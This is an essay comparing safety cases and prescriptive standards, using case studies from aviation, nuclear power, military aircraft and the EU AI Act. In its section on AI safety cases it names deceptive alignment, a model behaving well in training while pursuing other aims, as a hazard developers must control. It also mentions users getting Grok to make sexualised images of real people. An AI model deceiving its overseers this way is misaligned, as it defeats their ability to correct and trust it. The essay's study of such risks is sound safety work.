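A goal-based standard leaves the search for possible failures to the developer. Britain has used this approach more than most countries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and regulations from 1992 made this compulsory. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice back to the nuclear industry in the 1950s.

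A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this heater is acceptably unlikely to start a fire in a home". The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are whatever that reasoning takes for granted. Evidence and argument are easy to confuse. If the heater switched off in 500 test falls, that result is evidence, but the argument still needs reasons to think those falls resemble the ones that happen in living rooms.

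In a small safety case for the wireless heater, the maker argues that the heater has three serious fire hazards, that the design controls each of them, and that there are no others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The cord does not overheat | It carries twice its normal current for a week without damage | Owners don't coil it under a rug |
| The heater does not stay on after a fall | It switches off in 500 falls, in all directions | Dust doesn't jam the switch |
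| Starting it by phone does not ignite cloth lying on it | A heat sensor cuts the power in 200 trials with towels and bedding | The test fabrics are as flammable as those in homes |
| The engineers have identified all the serious fire hazards | Four engineers searched for two days and read 200 accident reports | Whatever they missed is rare or harmless |

The claim that the engineers have found every serious hazard is the weakest. Suppose the maker is 99% sure of each of the other three claims and 80% sure of this one. The chance that at least one of the four is false is at most the sum of the doubts, which is 23%. If expensive testing cuts the doubt about cords, falls and cloth to 0.1% each, the sum is still 20.3%.

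So the safety case also contains a list, and the maker has to claim that it is complete. This is still an improvement on the committee's list. The engineers wrote their list for this particular heater, so it includes the phone. The committee's five items are also enough only if nothing important is missing, but nobody had to write that down or defend it. In a safety case, a reviewer can see the claim and ask why two days were enough.

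A maker can hide the weakness by claiming only that it has dealt with "all identified hazards". That claim is much easier to prove, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the heater is safe. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, used a claim of almost this form to illustrate one of seven traps in writing safety cases.

Sometimes the argument doesn't need the list. If the maker uses a heating element that physically cannot get hot enough to light cloth, the argument covers phones, timers, towels and ways of covering a heater that nobody has imagined. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that a nuclear power reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. They consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is improbable. But such an argument covers only one kind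 of harm at a time, and the cooler element doesn't protect against a fault in the plug.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to build software to its specification. They blame the earlier steps of the traditional process, in which engineers work out what could cause harm and check that their safety requirements deal with it. Their example is the 737 MAX, but Boeing had identified the hazard in that case and underrated it, so finding a hazard is not enough.

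### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence's contractors and staff had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were both, including H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's project team later rated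 H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave thought the underlying cause was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a form to fill in. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, adds that the safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed.

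The Nimrod fire is weak evidence about unforeseen dangers, though people often cite it as proof that safety cases don't work. The engineers had recorded the hot pipe and given it a number, so nobody had to foresee anything new about the pipe to prevent the fire. The refuelling overflow is a better example of a missed hazard, but Haddon-Cave blamed carelessness rather than the limits of what engineers can foresee. He thought a competent safety case would have identified the danger from the refuelling equipment.

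The accident does show that an open-ended method can become mechanical. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, obscure language and equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

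Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted the ministry to write them itself, keep them short and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but not the new name.

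### Confirmation bias

Leveson, the engineer who described accidents in which no part breaks, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) is one of several papers in which she examines the method. Her main criticism, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents alongside Haddon-Cave's, is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer asked to show that a heater is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is safe, and to find it. She may discover dangers she would otherwise have missed if she is asked to set fire to a towel with it instead.

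Some safety engineers think the problem is worse. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Others see no special problem with safety cases. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 reply to Leveson on a mailing list, points out that companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. It reports no systematic bias in how assessors approached either. That is one person's impression of colleagues he respects, and people are not very good at noticing bias in those they respect. But the reply is right that a manufacturer who has to meet a list of criteria also wants a particular answer. Habli and colleagues reject some of Leveson's other criticisms but find the one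 about confirmation bias credible.

Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in work on safety cases, and propose several remedies. Anyone reviewing a case can attach a "defeater", a reason why a step might be wrong. For the heater, one might be "the heat sensor is on the left, and the towel may cover only the right side". The maker must refute each defeater or openly accept the risk, and the record stays in the file for later reviewers. Someone can also write a counter-case, which argues that the product is dangerous. This is close to Popper's advice to scientists to try to refute their own theories.

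They also want engineers to ask how much each piece of evidence should change their confidence. Suppose the maker is 80% sure that its list of hazards is complete, and the same four engineers search again and find nothing. Having already overlooked a missing hazard once, they would have perhaps a 10% chance of spotting it the second time. By Bayes' rule, the maker's confidence should rise only to about 82%. If an independent team with a 50% chance of spotting it had done the second search instead, the same result should raise confidence from 80% to about 89%.

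Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an argument only if it is "indefeasible", meaning that the people judging it can't conceive of any new information that would change their minds. This is a good test of whether engineers have dealt with every doubt they have, but it shares the familiar weakness of missing doubts that haven't occurred to them. The food inspector who never thought of contaminated test strips would have met this standard.

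Independent review helps only if the reviewer examines the safety case thoroughly, and appointing an independent adviser did not ensure this for the Nimrod. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Kelly warns that a safety case needs one person with the skill to write it and another with the skill to attack it, and that the second is often missing. He also warns against "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody opens again after approval. A sound safety argument may stop being valid when the maker updates the phone app.

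### UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, is meant to combine these remedies with the strengths of a list. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published it in 2020. Its main author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The developer has to write a safety case, and an independent assessor has to check it. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors or set a pass mark for driving.

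The standard also contains long lists of hazards, good practices and common mistakes for the developer to consider. Some of these prompts are mandatory, while the developer can set others aside by giving a reason. A prompt might lead the developer to consider whether the vehicle can recognise a person in a wheelchair or someone lying in the road, but it doesn't prescribe the answer.

These prompts are reminders, like a surgical checklist, so a gap in them does less harm than a gap in a list of criteria. Koopman's prompts also make it somewhat easier to believe that engineers have identified all the hazards, because the engineers started from other people's experience as well as their own. There is some danger that developers will answer every prompt and stop there, as the inspectors Braithwaite and Braithwaite described ticked the items they hadn't looked at.

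UL 4600 also requires the developer to check the safety case against data collected from vehicles on the road, using measurements called safety performance indicators. Suppose the case claims that a vehicle detects a pedestrian too late at most once per million kilometres, and a fleet drives three million kilometres in a month. The developer should expect at most about three late detections. If there are fifteen, the claim is almost certainly false, whatever the cause.

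Like the clause that fails a heater model after two fires, the indicator doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the danger. But a late detection usually happens without an accident, so the developer may learn of the problem before anyone dies. The indicator works only for claims that somebody has thought to measure, and it can't give much warning of a disaster that happens without near misses beforehand.

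### Safety cases for AI models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and OpenAI adopted them in 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares published proposals for AI safety cases with established practice in other industries. It finds that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea but left out much of the method.

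Their main complaint is about timing. Most of the proposals justify releasing a model that already exists, by arguing that tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers do test engines by firing birds at them, but they argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. For an AI model, that would mean including choices such as what to leave out of the training data. This matters for unforeseen dangers because testers can only look for behaviour they have thought of. If a model has never learned how to culture a dangerous virus, that could block misuses which no tester tried, much as the cool element protects towels that no engineer imagined. (Developers can't fully remove such knowledge from the enormous amount of text that models learn from, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge.)

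Feakins and colleagues also doubt that AI developers have settled which hazards to include. A framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether pursuing the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when it does that much damage. Ignoring smaller cases would be unwise because they may be the only warning of a larger one. The Nimrod fleet, for example, had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that caused no alarm.

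Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators could eventually turn safety case arguments into firm rules. Such rules would again give developers a fixed list of criteria to meet. Feakins and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of a safety case, which is to argue that a particular system is safe in a particular setting.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on "risk cases", arguments that a system is dangerous, which Clymer and colleagues want reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave proposed a new name for a single document, while Clymer and colleagues suggest a second document that argues the other side, which is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's counter-case. The second document seems a good idea even if the ministry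 rejected the new name.

Feakins and colleagues give their own example, in which the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by arguing that the developer has controlled two dangers throughout the system's life. The first is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different aims. They offer this as a basic illustration, so it would be unfair to expect it to be complete. But the top claim follows only if there are no other routes to catastrophe, and that was also the weakest step in the heater's safety case.

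That step is harder for an AI developer than for a heater maker. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it. A hospital and a bank may build products on the same model, and those products could hurt people in completely different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the companies building the products should analyse the hazards, and the model's developer should work out which general claims would help those companies most. They also think current testing methods, such as having experts try to provoke bad behaviour, give very little confidence compared with what engineers expect for aircraft.

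Feakins and colleagues judge AI safety cases by how closely they follow established practice, which assumes that established practice works. Habli, one of the three, had already written with Alexander and Hawkins that the evidence for this is poor. A safety case that departs from established practice may well be mistaken, but the departure alone doesn't show that it is.

### Do goals work better than prescriptions?

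Rae and McDermid asked whether evidence could favour goal-based or prescriptive standards, and the question is still open. They argue that goal-based regulation has certain benefits if its supporters' assumptions are right and certain pitfalls if they are wrong, so it would help to test those assumptions directly. One assumption is that the people checking a product are competent enough to judge an argument. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) outlines experiments to test whether standards without detailed prescriptions demand more competent regulators, as people often claim. Holloway and Johnson presumably did not expect anyone to fund the experiments, since they list "fantasy" among the paper's keywords.

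Habli and colleagues looked for research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money, and found very little. The main review relies on published papers and interviews in which people describe their own work. Other reports describe successful projects that used safety cases, but don't show how those projects would have gone without them. Finding out would mean building the same aircraft with and without a safety case, and nobody is likely to pay for that. Habli and colleagues don't conclude that safety cases fail, and they point out that most safety methods lack good evidence too. The rival view, that engineers would do better to follow very detailed standards for each kind of product, is no better supported.

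Accident figures are unlikely to show whether prescriptive rules or safety cases prevent more accidents. Suppose two countries have 200 oil platforms each. The first uses prescriptive rules and averages one major accident per 1,000 platform-years, and the second uses safety cases and has half that rate. Over 50 years we would expect ten accidents in the first country and five in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, and by then both countries would probably have changed their rules several times.

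It may be more practical to compare how well each method finds dangers. Researchers could plant several faults in a product's design, give one group of reviewers a list and another group a safety case for that product, and count how many faults each group catches. Some of the faults should be ones that the list doesn't cover. This would not measure safety directly, but both methods depend on finding dangers. There is already a hint from the Australian nursing homes, where the broad items worked well for unforeseen neglect but not for medication errors.

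A committee of the US National Academies compared prescriptive and performance-based regulation and recommended neither for every case. It noted that regulators often combine them and that the labels are confusing. It advised choosing a design that suits the safety problem and accounts for what the regulator and the companies can do. This advice is sensible, but it makes safety cases hardest to use for new technologies, where they might be most useful. A fixed list is likely to have the largest gaps for a new technology, but the fewest people outside the company understand the product well enough to challenge its safety argument.

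## How standards are revised after new failures

Regulators who rely on lists usually repair them after something has gone wrong. The repair has five steps:

1. Someone reports the failure.
2. Investigators decide whether the product broke a criterion, met a badly written one, or failed in a way that no criterion covers.
3. The regulator imposes an interim measure, such as a recall.
4. The regulator or committee changes the text.
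5. Makers and owners bring existing products under the new text.

After the towel fire, the fire brigade might report the wireless heater to market inspectors, who find that it met all five items but stop its sale. The committee then adds an item requiring that a heater covered by a towel not set the towel on fire, and the maker fits heat sensors to the heaters it has already sold.

### What can go wrong at each step

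Rules for reporting failures often rely on fixed lists too. Under the US regulation *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR, an aircraft manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect has caused any of 13 listed occurrences, such as an engine failure or a fire started by a faulty system. The rule exempts failures that the manufacturer attributes to improper maintenance or use, and it does not cover an unusual event that causes none of the 13. A separate list, for some aircraft that fly far from any airport where they could land, also covers unforeseen events because it includes "any event that would jeopardize the safe flight and landing".

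The remedy depends on whether investigators find that the maker broke a criterion or that no criterion covered the failure. If the maker broke one, the regulator needs better enforcement, and adding another may achieve nothing. A maker would prefer the finding that no criterion applied, since it then broke no rule, while a committee would prefer to learn that the maker ignored a good one.

The regulator has to choose an interim measure before anyone is sure of the cause. It may do too little, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash, or too much, as it would if it stopped the sale of a heater for a whole winter because of a fire started by a faulty wall socket.

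Changing the text of a standard takes longer, because people have to draft the change, comment on it and argue about its cost. Manufacturers remain interested throughout this process, often after the public has stopped paying attention.

The new text may also do nothing about products already in use. Suppose 40,000 wireless heaters are in people's homes, a tenth of the owners respond to the recall letter, and each remaining heater has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a towel fire each year. The remaining 36,000 heaters would cause about 18 fires over ten years.

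### Special conditions and airworthiness directives

American aviation law provides for new criteria both before and after a failure. An aircraft must normally meet the rules in force when its maker applied for approval. But if the FAA finds those rules inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature", section 21.16 of the aviation regulations requires it to prescribe special conditions, which are extra criteria that give the same level of safety as the existing rules.

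Special conditions let the regulator write criteria for one aircraft model before anybody has been hurt. They work only if someone recognises that a feature is novel and can identify its dangers. The regulations also contain a residual clause, which requires the FAA to find that no feature or characteristic makes an airliner unsafe before approving it. This clause makes the list open in the sense used here, but it does not specify what engineers should look for.

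If a danger appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or stop using a product. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA must first find that the product has an unsafe condition that other products of the same design probably have or will develop. An operator who ignores a directive breaks the law on every flight. Operators may deal with the danger another way if the FAA approves.

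An airworthiness directive concerns one design, so the FAA can issue it quickly, but it may leave the same danger in other aircraft. In October 2011 the FAA ordered owners of the Cessna Citation CJ4, a small business jet, to replace its lithium-ion main battery after one caught fire on the ground. The order did not apply to the Boeing 787, which also used lithium-ion batteries and which the FAA had approved two months earlier.

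The FAA has to write a general rule for dangers that many designs share. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) gives an early example. The general rules for batteries dated from 1965 and largely reworded older ones. As nickel-cadmium batteries became more common in small aircraft, battery fires and failures increased, and in 1977 and 1978 the FAA added rules for these batteries in large aircraft.

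A general rule can also apply to old designs. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, killing all 230 people on board. In 2001 the FAA told manufacturers to review the fuel tanks of most large jet and turboprop airliners approved since 1958, and to develop changes to any that could ignite fuel vapour. They had 18 months to do both, but the FAA could extend the deadline for designing the changes.

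### The Boeing 787 battery

Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in March 2003 and told the FAA in 2004 that it wanted to use two identical lithium-ion batteries. One would be the main battery, and the other would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. No large airliner had used permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries before, so the FAA issued nine special conditions for them in September 2007.

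The FAA explained that makers of phones and electric cars had reported problems with overcharging, over-discharging and flammable battery contents. It also warned that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that cause thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. Condition 2 required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. Condition 6 required protection against the heat from a short circuit in the battery or any of its cells. A pilots' union asked for several changes, including a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions were intended to prevent such fires and issued them unchanged.

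On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in an empty Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston. The auxiliary power unit's battery was on fire, and firefighters took about an hour and 40 minutes to bring it under control. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing in Takamatsu. Both airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA grounded the six 787s in American service, and other countries grounded theirs too.

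The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) found that a short circuit inside one cell of the Boston battery had caused thermal runaway, which spread to the other seven. Boeing had considered such a short circuit but assumed that only the affected cell would give off smoke. It based this assumption mainly on a November 2006 test in which GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, drove a nail through a cell and the cells beside it did not vent.

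That battery was an early version. GS Yuasa tested it at the temperature of a typical flight and did not electrically ground its case, although the case would be grounded on the aircraft. After the fires, the NTSB repeated the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature, 70 °C, and thermal runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests, and runaway spread in both tests that used a grounded case, one of which was at only 30 °C.

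Boeing had also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this on GS Yuasa's record of some 14,000 industrial cells, none of which had failed, but the NTSB found no documented comparison between conditions in industry and on an aircraft. The 787 fleet had two failures in less than 52,000 flight hours, while the predicted rate implied one in about 190 times as many hours.

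There had been two earlier warnings. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger, and in July 2009 another vented during a laboratory test. Both times, engineers suspected short circuits inside the cells together with faulty charging, and they added protection against faulty charging. The FAA knew about both events. These revisions followed failures, as in the five steps, but they addressed ways a runaway could start and did nothing to stop one from spreading.

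The special conditions already covered the hazard that caused the fires. Condition 2 prohibited exactly what happened, and condition 6 mentioned short circuits in individual cells. The weakness was in how Boeing showed that the battery complied. The NTSB found that none of the agreed documents connected each condition to the assumptions and tests used to show compliance, and that the FAA never asked for a test that forced a cell into runaway. A tenth condition would probably have made little difference, because Boeing would have used the same false assumption to show that the battery met it.

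The NTSB recommended a thermal runaway test under the worst conditions, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. It also recommended that the FAA consult independent experts early when a manufacturer proposes new technology. The second recommendation addresses the deeper problem, because no one will think to test an assumption until somebody questions it.

### A repair that did not need the cause

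Boeing put more insulation between the cells, changed the charger, and sealed the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The FAA required these changes in a directive that took effect on 26 April 2013, 109 days after the Boston fire. Nobody had established what started the short circuit, and France's accident investigators later asked the NTSB to say so in its findings.

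The enclosure is useful whatever causes the failure, much like the heating element that cannot get hot enough to light a towel. *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* records that the main battery of another Japan Airlines 787 failed at a gate on 14 January 2014, but this time the damage did not spread beyond one cell. The redesign hadn't eliminated cell failures, but it seems to have made them much less dangerous. One incident is weak evidence, though, and one cell failing on the ground is an easier test than eight failing in flight.

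The FAA has since improved its wording. The 2007 text referred to heat from a short circuit, while the FAA's *Special conditions* (2022) refers to heat from "any failure" of a battery or its cells, so it applies even when nobody foresaw the cause.

However, the FAA was still writing such conditions one aircraft at a time. Its *Special Conditions* (2026) for three models of business jet treat rechargeable lithium batteries as novel or unusual, nearly 20 years after the FAA first did so for an airliner. The 787's battery conditions are number 359 in the series for large aircraft and the business jets' are number 887, which suggests that the FAA issued more than 500 sets in between. Writing separate conditions makes it easy to improve the wording each time, but a lesson reaches each new aircraft only if the people writing its conditions remember it.

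### Three Mile Island and the design-basis list

Nuclear regulators traditionally used a list of design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to withstand without endangering the public. The best-known American example is the sudden break of the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The plant's owner must show, among other things, that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below about 1,200 °C even if one safety component also failed. Regulators reasoned that a plant that could survive the worst cases could also survive milder ones.

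On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The plant could have withstood the leak if its emergency pumps had kept running at full strength. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. A reading from another instrument wrongly led them to think the system contained too much water, so they cut the flow from the pumps. About half of the core melted.

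The large pipe break was a poor guide to this accident because it happens so fast that automatic systems handle most of the response, while a small leak gives people hours in which to misunderstand it. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that the industry and its regulator had concentrated too much on large breaks. The stuck valve was an ordinary fault, but the design basis did not cover its combination with confusing instruments and a wrong decision.

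In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed both reactors, asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the company had not sent them out by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

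The operators' emergency instructions changed after the accident. The old ones told operators what to do in each listed accident, so they first had to work out which accident they were having. The new ones start from symptoms, such as falling pressure or an overheating core, and explain how to restore cooling, so operators can follow them without knowing what went wrong.

Other changes responded more directly to the accident. When cladding overheats, it reacts with steam and produces hydrogen. Designers had assumed that about 1% of the cladding would react in the large pipe break, but at Three Mile Island nearly half did, and the hydrogen burned inside the containment, the strong structure around the reactor. In December 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required some plants with small containments to fill those containments with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn.

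### Fukushima

Reactors of that type at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, also had nitrogen in their containments. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded nearly all the emergency generators. The design basis was a tsunami of about six metres. Three cores melted, and hydrogen leaked from the containments into the surrounding buildings, which had no nitrogen, and exploded.

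The plant also depended on the assumption that someone would soon repair failed power lines or generators. Japanese guidance therefore did not require designers to consider a long loss of alternating current, but restoring outside power took more than a week.

As with Three Mile Island, there had been a warning. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more study. TEPCO had not changed the design basis in response by the time the tsunami came, so the list of criteria left out a danger that the company had at least partly identified.

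Four months after the accident, a task force of NRC staff published a review of American rules, *Recommendations for Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*. Over several decades, the NRC had dealt with dangers beyond the design basis as they came to light, sometimes with rules and sometimes by encouraging voluntary programmes. A 1988 rule, for example, required plants to cope with a loss of alternating current, but typically only for four or eight hours. The task force called this mix of rules and programmes a "patchwork", in which inspectors paid much less attention to some protections than to others.

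The commissioners did not adopt the more coherent framework the task force wanted, but in March 2012 they ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power. They made the order a permanent rule in 2019. Plants must be able to keep or restore cooling of the core and spent fuel, and to preserve the containment, after losing all alternating current and normal access to cooling water. Most plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry keeps more in two national depots.

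This rule requires those functions for natural events too severe for the design basis, and a separate part covers large fires and explosions. People sometimes say it requires them whatever starts the accident, which is slightly too broad. Within those groups, the requirements are based on the damage, whether a flood, a storm or an earthquake caused it, so an engineer can prepare for a flood whose height nobody predicted.

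But a rule that starts from damage has to specify which damage. This one specifies the loss of alternating current, while the flood at Fukushima also disabled the batteries at two of the three reactors that melted down. The portable equipment also has to survive whatever disables the plant. The commissioners voted three to two to remove a requirement that the plans allow for recalculated flood and earthquake hazards, so a plant could in principle store its pumps in an area that would flood according to the latest estimate.

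### Changing the lists in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers had to extend the AI Act before they had passed it. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, but a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer program has no single purpose. Member states began to add provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own set of duties for such models.

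The EU's final AI Act, from 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the duties in it began to apply in August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a proxy for risk, and the Commission can change it.

This revision followed the release of a popular product, ChatGPT, rather than an accident. ChatGPT exposed a category missing from the EU's bill, although negotiators had begun work on it a year earlier. The timing was lucky because they could still edit the bill. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have needed a new law to amend the old one.

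Article 7 provides a quicker way to update the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or employment, and is at least as risky as the uses already on the list. Parliament and the member states then have three months to block the change, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission considers both whether a use has already caused harm and whether there is serious concern that it will, so it can add a use before it causes harm.

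For example, the list includes software that prices life and health insurance. The Commission could probably add car insurance if it found a comparable risk, because access to essential services is one of the eight areas. It could not use Article 7 to add a chatbot that makes lonely teenagers dependent on it, because no area covers companionship. It is therefore fairly easy to extend the list of uses but not the list of areas.

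The Commission can't extend the Act's list of banned practices this way. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 contained no ban on sexual imagery. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Lawmakers then added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, and the timing suggests Grok was the main reason. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force and that the bans apply from 2 December.

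This danger was also already known. In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women caused a scandal. The same amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so companies will have to comply with the new bans a year before the duties for the older list of high-risk uses.

### From failure to binding change

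| Failure or event | Binding change | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 787 battery fire, 7 January 2013 | Grounding, 16 January 2013 | 9 days |
| 787 battery fire, 7 January 2013 | Directive on redesigned battery, 26 April 2013 | 3½ months |
| Grok images, about January 2026 | EU bans apply, 2 December 2026 | About 11 months |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | NRC order on long power losses, 12 March 2012 | 1 year |
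| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | NRC hydrogen rule, 2 December 1981 | 2 years 8 months |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| TWA 800, 17 July 1996 | FAA fuel-tank review, 6 June 2001 | 4 years 11 months |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | Permanent NRC rule, 9 September 2019 | 8 years 6 months |

Orders that covered one design, or a few dozen plants whose owners the regulator already knew, took between nine days and a year. General rules mostly took years. Part of that delay is a fault, and part comes from letting people object to a rule before they have to obey it. The ban on intimate imagery came faster because lawmakers already had an amending bill before them.

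These few cases are famous, and famous accidents probably get faster attention than obscure ones. The times also depend on which event we count from. The redesigned 787 battery took almost six and a half years if we count from the first battery fire in November 2006. Counting from Davis-Besse adds 18 months to the figure for Three Mile Island.

Delays in revising a standard matter more when the product spreads quickly. Suppose a new heater goes from 1,000 homes to 1,000,000 in two years. If a committee takes three years to respond to the first fire, a thousand times as many people will be exposed by the time it finishes. Aircraft makers deliver only a few dozen planes in the first year or so, which is one reason grounding the 787 was bearable. Developers can offer an AI model to millions of people on its first day.

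### Lists that only grow

Lists of criteria tend to get longer because committees have more reason to add items than to delete them. After an accident, a committee can point to the people a new item would have saved. Deleting an item saves some unknown makers a little money, and the committee's members will be blamed if anything goes wrong. The Kemeny commission warned that regulations can become so long and complex that they harm safety, and American nursing-home inspection, with its thousand items, seems to have reached that point.

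It is also hard to tell which items are useless. If no heater has started a fire by tipping over in the past ten years, the tilt test may be unnecessary, or it may be the reason there were no fires. The accident record looks the same in both cases. The committee would need other evidence, such as records from a country without the test or experiments on heaters with the tip-over switch removed.

Regulators do sometimes remove requirements. In 2003 the NRC dropped its requirement for devices that remove hydrogen after a large pipe break, because research had shown that hydrogen from such a break posed little threat to the containment. It kept the protections against the much larger amounts that a melting core can produce. Article 7 of the AI Act likewise allows the Commission to remove a use from the high-risk list if this doesn't reduce overall protection.

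Committees could make items easier to delete by recording, next to each one, which failure it is meant to prevent and what evidence would show that it is no longer needed. When members retire, their successors would then know an item's purpose before deleting it.

### Overreacting to the last accident

One accident shows that a failure can happen but gives little information about how often it does. Suppose there has been one heater fire involving a towel in a million heater-years. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one such fire in 40 million heater-years to more than five per million. A committee that spends its whole budget on preventing these fires may be addressing its most serious danger or a freak event.

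A remedy can also create a new danger. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 without enough lifeboats, American lawmakers required ships to carry more. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, a passenger steamer on the Great Lakes, rolled over at its dock in Chicago and killed 844 people, a few weeks after its owners had added lifeboats and rafts to the upper decks. The economist George Hilton argued in *Eastland* (1995) that the extra weight finally made the ship capsize. The ship had been unstable for years, so the added weight was not the only cause, but nobody had tested the ship's stability after the lifeboats and rafts were added.

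If the two failures on the 787 had turned out to be bad luck in an otherwise reliable design, grounding it would have looked excessive in hindsight, but the FAA still had good reason not to wait for a third. A temporary measure can reasonably be stricter than a permanent one, because the regulator can withdraw it when investigators learn more.

### When the first accident could be irreversible

Revising standards after accidents relies on people and institutions surviving to learn from them. Everybody survived the 787 fires, and even after Fukushima there was still a regulator and an industry that could learn from the accident. If a single failure could do irreparable damage, such as releasing a pathogen that spreads around the world, a rule issued nine days later may be as useless as one issued after eight years.

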